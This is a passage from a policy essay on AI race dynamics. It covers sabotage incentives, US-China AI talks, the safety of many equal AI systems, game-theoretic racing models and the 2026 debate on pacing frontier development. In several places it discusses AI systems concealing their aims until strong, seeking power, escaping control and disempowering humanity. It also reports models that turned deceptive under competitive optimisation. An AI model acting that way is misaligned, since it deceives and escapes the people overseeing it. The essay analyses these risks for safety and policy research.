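Arnold fears a version of Schelling's burglar problem, in which each side attacks the other's projects early because it expects an attack on its own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is more doubtful that states would go to war over AI, because policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. But leaders who could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban Missile Crisis. Ignorance may therefore prevent war in the early years but make leaders react more suddenly once they understand the threat.

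### What sabotage is worth near a ceiling

The commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that states have reason to sabotage rivals because of the gap between them, not because of how capable their AI is. The commenter accepts that states would have less reason to attack if they were confident the gap would stay small throughout.

The table shows what a two-month delay is worth at different times. It uses the same S-curve and assumptions as the earlier table on preventive attack, with a follower four months behind.

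| Years from the curve's midpoint | Leader's chance of winning | After a two-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 before | 52% | 51% |
| 1 before | 64% | 56% |
| Midpoint | 90% | 70% |
| 1 after | 72% | 62% |
| 2 after | 54% | 52% |

At the midpoint, the delay cuts the leader's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Two years later, it makes almost no difference, and hardly any government would risk a war for so small an effect. If the leader could win decisively at the midpoint, sabotage would be most valuable shortly before then and useless shortly after. A follower that waits for clear evidence of danger may therefore act too late.

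Sabotage by both sides could also prolong the danger. If each halved the other's speed, the leader would have the same lead at each level of capability, but the period when that lead was widest would last twice as long. The extra time would be worth having only if the two sides used it to reach an agreement.

A follower that expects to catch up at the ceiling might do better to focus on surviving until then. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends something similar for the United States, whether or not it is ahead. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. These measures would also make a rival's temporary lead less useful.

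The prospect of convergence wouldn't reassure a state that doesn't expect to reach the ceiling. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but have announced nothing like MAIM. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could help control escalation. If one country's data centre failed without explanation, for example, its government could ask the other about it before assuming sabotage.

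Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China said the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

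A rule about military decisions would limit how states use AI, whereas MAIM is about how they develop it. Reports of the Shenzhen talks contain nothing about a threshold for dangerous AI research, data centre inspections or a response to violations. Formal models suggest these gaps matter. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), two governments that would both prefer a joint pause still press ahead if neither can monitor the other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find that restraint is harder to sustain when developers can hide their latest capabilities.

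## Would a world of many equal AI systems be safe for people?

Many equal AI systems would probably be safer for people than one dominant system if the systems mostly fail independently and a friendly minority is enough to protect everyone. Research on today's models casts doubt on the first condition, and nobody knows whether the second holds.

A balance among AI systems could also last without doing people any good. In the late nineteenth century, the European powers kept a rough balance among themselves while they divided up most of Africa.

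Near-equality among AI systems may help a balance of power last. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that an AI system unsure whether it is ahead has good reason to defend itself rather than attack, because its attack is less likely to succeed and a rival is more likely to attack it. But equals can still have an incentive to strike first. If the systems act on their own goals, how people fare depends on those goals.

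### One gamble or a hundred

In a thought experiment, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AI system has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good result. If a large population of systems coexists, about 10% of them will be on humanity's side.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a large population of AI systems. People might survive as long as enough of the systems are aligned, and might also gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

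But with many systems, people will almost certainly have about 10% of them as allies, which helps only if 10% is enough. The table shows the chance of having enough allies among 100 systems. In the middle column, there is a 50% chance that either all or none of the systems are allies, for example because they rely on the same alignment method.

| Share of systems that must be aligned | Independent failures | 50% chance of a shared fate | Always a shared fate |
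|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 54% | 10% |
| 10% | 55% | 32% | 10% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 5% | 10% |

If each AI system has a 10% chance of siding with people, and people need only 5% of the systems on their side, a hundred independent systems are far safer than one. If people need 20%, a single system is safer. If the systems always all side with people or all don't, a hundred systems give people the same 10% chance as one.

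The share of resources that people's allies would need depends on how the other systems behave. Allies with a tenth of all resources could protect people if their rivals were busy opposing each other. If all the other systems combined against them, the allies would have only about a 1% chance of winning under the contest formula with m = 2.

Aligned systems may also be slightly less capable, because alignment adds constraints. A capability ceiling would remove this disadvantage if the constraints only slowed a system's development, but not if the system's values ruled out effective tactics such as deception.

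### Do AI systems fail together?

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that different companies' models often have similar designs and training methods, and overlapping training data. Distillation, which *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes as routine for open models, may pass on the leading models' flaws along with their abilities.

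In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer. They also measured how different the models were by compressing their answers to unrelated, open-ended questions, because two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together.

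On a scale of shared mistakes where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, the most similar pairs of models averaged 0.167. The most different pairs averaged 0.086, about half that, but they still made the same mistakes more often than chance would predict.

Backups are less useful when they make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

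More capable models may behave more alike. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in 64 trading scenarios. The researchers set aside the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The rest was more similar between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

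If the remaining behaviour has variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between models, the variance of the average of N models is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N.

Adding models shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. In the experiment, a single model had a variance of 0.021 and the first term was about 0.010, so even an unlimited number of models would have roughly halved the variance.

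Seven models give only 21 pairs to compare, which is thin evidence for a general link with capability. But if the link is real, AI systems would become worse at catching each other's mistakes as they converged, unless they stopped making mistakes altogether.

These experiments tested answers, programs and trades, so they don't show whether AI systems would acquire harmful goals together. Systems at the same capability ceiling could still have different goals, but a hidden flaw in an alignment method that every developer used could affect all their systems at once. *On First Critical Tries in AI Alignment* considers a case in which many AI systems seek power at about the same time, without coordinating, and together disempower humanity.

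Greater variety would make such a shared failure less likely, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that it could make it harder to align every system by the same method. Similarly, additional AI projects make a single winner less likely, but they make it harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking AI, or to find and disable it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore doubt that more projects would make people safer overall.

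### What competition rewards

Even systems that start out aligned may not stay that way. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will favour selfish systems. Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that each generation resembles the one before, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems could meet all three conditions, since developers copy and modify the designs that succeed.

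Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI not to break the law and a less responsible company telling its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will generally do better. Some developers may build altruistic AI, but Hendrycks expects other developers' less altruistic systems to outcompete it.

If growth is fast, selfish AI systems could soon overtake friendly ones that use even a small part of their resources to help people. Suppose selfish systems double their resources in each round of growth, while friendly systems grow by 90% because they spend the rest on people. Friendly systems that start with 90% of all resources will hold only 10% after about 86 rounds. That takes 86 years if each round lasts a year, but only about seven if each lasts a month. Convergence wouldn't prevent this, because when all systems are equally capable, spending on people is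 one of the few remaining differences that affect how fast they grow.

Experiments with language models show a similar pressure on a small scale. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose 6.3% alongside 14% more deceptive marketing, vote share rose 4.9% alongside 22.3% more disinformation, and social media engagement rose 7.5% alongside 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were explicitly instructed to stay truthful.

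The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that today's AI is more like a domesticated animal than a wild one, because people decide which systems to copy and can select for obedience. Competition can also improve safety. Airlines compete for passengers who want safe flights, and Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer.

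They accept that AI may be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors, because it has far more uses and its workings are more obscure. Domesticated AI could also be dangerous, since an army could select its AI for lethality. The comparison with airlines also depends on customers noticing danger. Plane crashes are widely reported, but someone who believes a deceptive advertisement may never find out that it was deceptive.

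Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI would be very dangerous if it "went feral", meaning that it copied itself and competed for resources without human supervision. Even then, they think intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry also doubts the common argument that AI would seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. In his view, the argument relies on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected.

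The dispute is therefore largely about who decides which systems multiply. If people decide, they can select against selfishness, provided they can detect it. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment is about systems that already pursue power on their own, so the comparison with domestication offers little reassurance about them.

### War, and the alternative of a single ruler

People could also become what Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a "civilian casualty" of conflict between AI systems, even if many of the systems were aligned. They acknowledge that if such conflict were likely to persist, humanity might be safer taking a one-time gamble on a single system.

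In their example, that gamble has a 10% chance of going well. If a world of many systems had a 1% chance each year of a war that destroyed humanity, people would have a 37% chance of surviving a century. At 2.3% a year, their chance of surviving a century would be about 10%, the same as the gamble's. Even at 1% a year, their chance of survival would fall below 10% after about 230 years, so the balance would remain the better choice only if the risk of war declined.

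A single dominant system could be dangerous even if it did exactly what its owners wanted, although it would have no rivals to fight and no competitors pushing it towards selfishness. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds technology research, warns that central control could permanently impose values that much of humanity rejects. So much power would also attract ruthless people to the organisation that held it. With many equal systems, one owner's abuses would face opposition from the others, but more people would have access to AI capable of designing weapons.

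### Average, best or worst

Fogelson and colleagues point out that the safety of a population of AI systems can depend on whether its average, best or worst member matters most. The average matters most if aligned systems can combine their defences, the best if one well-aligned system could protect everyone, and the worst if attack is so easy that a single misaligned system can cause a catastrophe.

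If 100 independent systems each have a 10% chance of being aligned, at least one will almost certainly be aligned, but there is practically no chance that all of them will be. Even if each system had a 99% chance, the chance that all 100 are aligned would be only 37%. At 99.9% each, it would be 90%.

Correlation would help people in this case. If the 100 systems were either all aligned or all misaligned, with a 99% chance of being aligned, people would be safe 99% of the time, compared with 37% if each system's alignment were independent. Whether variety among AI systems is desirable therefore depends on how easily one of them could do enormous damage.

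The danger can also grow even if AI systems misbehave less often. Fogelson and colleagues multiply the frequency of misaligned behaviour by the harm per instance, and that harm may rise as systems become more capable. If the frequency halves every year but the harm per instance triples, the expected harm rises by half each year. A capability ceiling could stop the harm per instance from growing, in which case further improvements in alignment would reduce the total. But the harm could keep growing if misaligned systems went on gaining resources.

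### Learning from failures

A world of many systems may give people more chances to correct their mistakes. A single dominant system has to be aligned the first time, because nobody could change it later if it resisted. If many systems have comparable power, the others might restrain one that misbehaved, as societies restrain criminals, and developers could then correct the flaw in later systems. Developers learned to make today's chatbots helpful through this kind of trial and error with weaker models.

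This argument assumes that people would survive the early failures. If developers need to see ten serious failures before they know how to prevent them, and people have a 90% chance of surviving each one, they have a 35% chance of surviving all ten. If the chance of surviving each one is 99%, the chance of surviving all ten is 90%. The chance of surviving each failure depends on whether the other systems share the failing system's flaw, would help people, and can defend against the attack in time.

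People may also notice some failures too late to learn from them. A system that concealed its aims might behave well until it was strong enough to act on them, and similar systems built in the meantime might have the same aims.

Researchers disagree about how much warning people will get. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. A Lawfare review objects that the book does not settle whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

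Developers can learn from weak systems even if one system later becomes dominant. In a world of many equal systems, they would also have a chance to learn from systems powerful enough to threaten humanity, but people are less likely to survive those systems' failures than the failures of weak ones.

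## Is racing worthwhile if leads do not last?

Racing for a short lead can still be worthwhile, but only if racing adds little risk or the leader has a good chance of making the lead permanent. A temporary lead earns profits and can give defenders a head start, but it is a poor reason to accept a much higher chance of disaster, because a disaster could be permanent.

### Weighing a lead against the risk

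The value of racing is roughly

(extra chance of leading × value of the lead while it lasts) − (extra chance of disaster × loss in a disaster).

Suppose a country receives benefits worth 10 a year and values each year's benefits 10% less than those of the year before. Its whole future is then worth 100. Leading in AI adds 5 a year while the lead lasts, so a permanent lead is worth 50. Racing raises the country's chance of leading by 20 percentage points but also adds 5 points to the chance of a disaster that destroys everything.

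| How long a lead lasts | Value of the lead | Gain from racing | Cost of the added risk | Net value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| 5 years | 20.5 | 4.1 | 5 | −0.9 |
| 10 years | 32.6 | 6.5 | 5 | +1.5 |
| Forever | 50 | 10 | 5 | +5 |

Racing becomes worthwhile when a lead lasts about 6.6 years. If racing raised the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, a one-year lead would be enough.

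Many people favour racing more because they fear a rival will lead than because they want to lead. Suppose the rival leads whenever the country doesn't, and the country loses 5 for each year the rival leads. The gain from racing then doubles, and a lead has to last only 2.7 years for racing to be worthwhile. Convergence weakens this motive too, since the rival's lead would also be temporary.

A short lead is worth more if the leader can use it to disarm its rivals or claim resources permanently. In the first example, racing for a one-year lead is worthwhile if the lead has more than a 44% chance of becoming permanent. The threshold falls to 17% if a rival would otherwise lead and have the same chance of making its lead permanent. Someone who expects AI systems to converge at a ceiling can therefore still favour racing if they think a brief lead is fairly likely to be decisive.

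### What a close race does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can compensate by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

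A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

If every team knows how capable the others are, the most capable team always wins. Its safety level is its lead Δ divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1:

s = Δ/e.

With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If the follower halves the gap, the leader lowers its safety level to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster rises to 60%.

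Convergence before the finish therefore makes this race more dangerous, unless it also makes losing less bad. If enmity falls to 0.5 because the loser expects to catch up soon, the chance of disaster with a lead of 0.4 is again only 20%.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with µ at 2, so capabilities can differ by twice as much as safety levels.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
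|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk, and having more teams usually does too. Knowing about rivals' progress also tends to raise it, because a team that sees a rival close behind has a strong reason to cut corners.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be extremely powerful, and the race in their model ends when somebody builds it. The model therefore describes how developers behave when they believe a lead is decisive. Developers who wrongly believed this would take the same risks for a much smaller gain.

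### When the case for racing undermines itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Supporters of racing assume that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and derive from them three dangers of racing.

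Rivals that see a state's AI project as a threat to their existence may go to war to stop it. A system that can defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its owner if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the people in charge of it might gain enough power at home to end liberal democracy. The state has to avoid all three dangers to benefit from winning the race.

If AI improves military power only gradually, Katzke and Futerman expect rivals to keep up by developing their own AI, so a race would bring no decisive advantage. Their argument is weaker in the middle case, where a lead is useful but not decisive, because such a lead would alarm rivals less. But they note that a state can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

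In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question how much the winner would gain. They think even the first developer of AGI (AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field) may have a lower chance of gaining a decisive advantage than it seems. Without that advantage, the race has no definite end, and the loser may eventually catch up.

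They describe the view they oppose as a prisoner's dilemma. The second column below gives the payoffs they assign to one side. The third subtracts 1.5 from the payoffs to racing to account for the risk of disaster. The fourth also reduces the loss from falling behind.

| What the two sides do | Prisoner's dilemma | With a risk of disaster | With a temporary lead as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
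| Only this side races | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If racing risks disaster, a side prefers to hold back when it expects its rival to hold back, but it still races when it expects the rival to race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think states could escape it by verifying each other's restraint. If any lead is also temporary, holding back is better whatever the rival does. The example depends only on the order of the payoffs, so it doesn't establish how short a lead has to be for this to hold.

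### When two states would rather pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be for states to prefer a pause out of self-interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause, and pausing carries no risk. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure drawn from surveys of AI researchers.

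A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states C. If the two are equally capable and the rival pauses, a state does best to pause when

C ≥ (W/0.3) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) − 1,

where σ measures uncertainty about who would win. If the rival races, the state does best to pause when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.3) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) − 1.

The table gives these thresholds for σ = 0.1, one of the values that Roussel and colleagues use.

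| Winner's advantage (W) | Cost of catastrophe that justifies pausing if the rival pauses | Cost that justifies pausing if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | Any | Any |

If the winner takes everything and a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good, each state does best to copy the other, so either a pause or a race can last. If the winner's advantage is only 0.1, each state does best to pause, whatever the other does.

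When one state is far ahead, the two may choose differently. Suppose the winner again takes everything, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, and the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both race or both pause. The leader then pauses because it will probably win anyway, but the follower races because cutting corners is its best hope of winning.

A short-lived lead would presumably give the winner a smaller advantage, which favours a pause. But Roussel and colleagues' model ends as soon as one state builds superintelligence, so it leaves out how long the lead lasts. They acknowledge that the loser might carry on and build its own. Convergence would then add a danger, because the second system could also escape control. If each system had an independent 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 28%.

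### Keeping to an agreed pace

Even if both sides prefer to go slowly, each may be tempted to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can change their speed of development at any time, between 0 and 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the leading company's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both companies face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

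Which outcomes can last depends on the effective hazard, roughly the average rate of disaster during a race:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain an agreed pace.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, either a race or an agreed pace can last.
- Above (1 − g)α, an agreed pace can last, but the strategy of always racing no longer can.

The two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 when g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1. Faster safety research lowers both because it reduces what a company gives up by keeping to the safe pace.

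In this model, pacing can require the leader to give up its lead by pausing while the follower catches up. The two then advance together at the speed of safety research, having converged by choice rather than because they reached a capability ceiling.

Secrecy makes cheating more attractive. If each company sees its rival's progress only after a delay L, a company that breaks the agreement can build a lead of L(1 − g) before the other responds, where g is the safe pace as a fraction of maximum speed. With a four-month delay and a safe pace of half the maximum speed, the cheater gains a lead equal to two months' work at full speed.

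At low levels of risk, no agreement holds, however short the delay. At middling levels, an agreement holds if the delay is short enough, and at high levels one can hold however long the delay is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay.

They assume that once the rival discovers the cheating, both companies race at full speed and the cheater's lead never shrinks. If the rival could instead copy the cheater's work, or if both were close to a capability ceiling, the lead would shrink and the cheater would gain less. AI research leaks easily, which makes a lead less valuable and may therefore make a pacing agreement easier to keep.

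Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes a race more dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that it helps companies avoid one. The results differ because teams in the Armstrong model choose their safety levels once and have no agreement to protect, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to hurry. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to each other over time. They can use the same information to detect cheating, and are less likely to cheat because they expect rivals to respond.

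### What a short lead is good for

If AI systems converge, the best argument for racing is that even a temporary lead is profitable. A company that leads for only four months of every year can charge more than its rivals during those months, then renew its lead by spending the profits on its next model. This is a good commercial reason to compete, but it doesn't justify a risk that falls mainly on people who don't share in the profits.

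A lead can also give a company time for safety work. A company four months ahead could pause development for nearly four months to test its models without losing first place. But racing makes dangerous capabilities arrive sooner for everyone. If it brings them forward by a year and produces a four-month lead, the leader has eight months less to prepare than if nobody had raced.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a careful leader can also change how its rivals behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then became much more interested in the same practices. This "race to the top" works best for the leading company, but Amodei accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Practices that spread this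 way could outlast the lead.

Racing may be worthwhile even for a company or state that cannot win, because a leader has less time to disable a rival that is close behind. If an attack takes two weeks longer than a defence, for example, a follower that starts a week late can still defend itself in time.

This is probably the strongest strategic argument for racing if leads are short. However, in *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader takes fewer precautions when a follower is closer. The follower's effort therefore makes domination less likely but an accident more likely, so it is worthwhile only if domination is the greater danger.

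### Claude Mythos Preview as a head start for defenders

Anthropic used part of a lead for defence in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software. On June 9 it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

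The selected organisations thus had about nine weeks before the public could use a model of that class. They had about 30 weeks before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which outscores Fable 5 on a general index, though that doesn't mean it is as good at hacking. If defenders repaired 5% of the remaining flaws each week, they would have repaired 37% of the original flaws after nine weeks and 79% after 30. A lead of a few months can therefore be very useful to defenders even if rivals later catch up completely.

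The benefit of the head start is less certain. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them, which defenders need to do first. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also showed a large jump in hacking ability that month, so Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was probably much shorter than its lead over open-weight models.

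The case also doesn't settle whether racing made software safer. If some company was going to build such a model soon, it helped that the first company to do so held it back. But competition may have led to the model being built sooner, in which case it also created some of the danger defenders then faced.

### The 2026 debate on pacing

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the speed of AI development. Fudenberg and Koh report 1,386 signatories.

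In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) joined the call in September. His reasons were that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace among democratic countries, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian ones. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI voiced support.

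Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and that the United States would keep its lead under coordinated pacing. But in December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best American one, so American companies could fall behind if they alone delayed by a year. Keeping the lead therefore requires China to slow down too, either by agreement or because export controls limit its computing power, and Amodei wants both.

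In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies. It would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and let the government control the pace of development more generally. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His opposition makes most sense if even a short lead could have lasting consequences.

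The speed limit would require companies to wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but that Anthropic has adopted only a 14-day wait for itself. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

The difference between waiting 14 days and 90 days matters if rivals don't wait. At the current pace measured by METR, the length of tasks that a rival's systems can complete would grow by about 9% in 14 days and 77% in 90. A company that waited would lose less ground than this, because it could continue its research with older models. But if it acted alone, waiting 90 days would put its lead at much greater risk than waiting 14, which may be why Amodei wants a law that binds everyone.

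Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per model generation hopelessly inadequate. Even over six generations, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop. For someone who expects the race to end in disaster, it hardly matters how long a lead lasts, because the leader would not escape the disaster either.

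Other critics think Amodei would slow down too much. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) agrees with President Trump that winning is what matters. This objection is much weaker if a country that falls behind can catch up within months than if it stays behind.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the United States needs to lead in, by how much and for how long. He doubts that a slightly better model would bring military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter.

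David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulation but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for the proposals outside the company.

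The charge of capture is most plausible if leads are naturally short, since a company that expected to stay ahead would have less need of rules to hold back its competitors. Amodei's rules could help or hurt competitors, depending on their details. A mandatory delay for models that advance the frontier would slow the leader more than its followers, helping them catch up. Audits and evaluators could hold back small companies, which would have to spend a larger share of their budgets on them.
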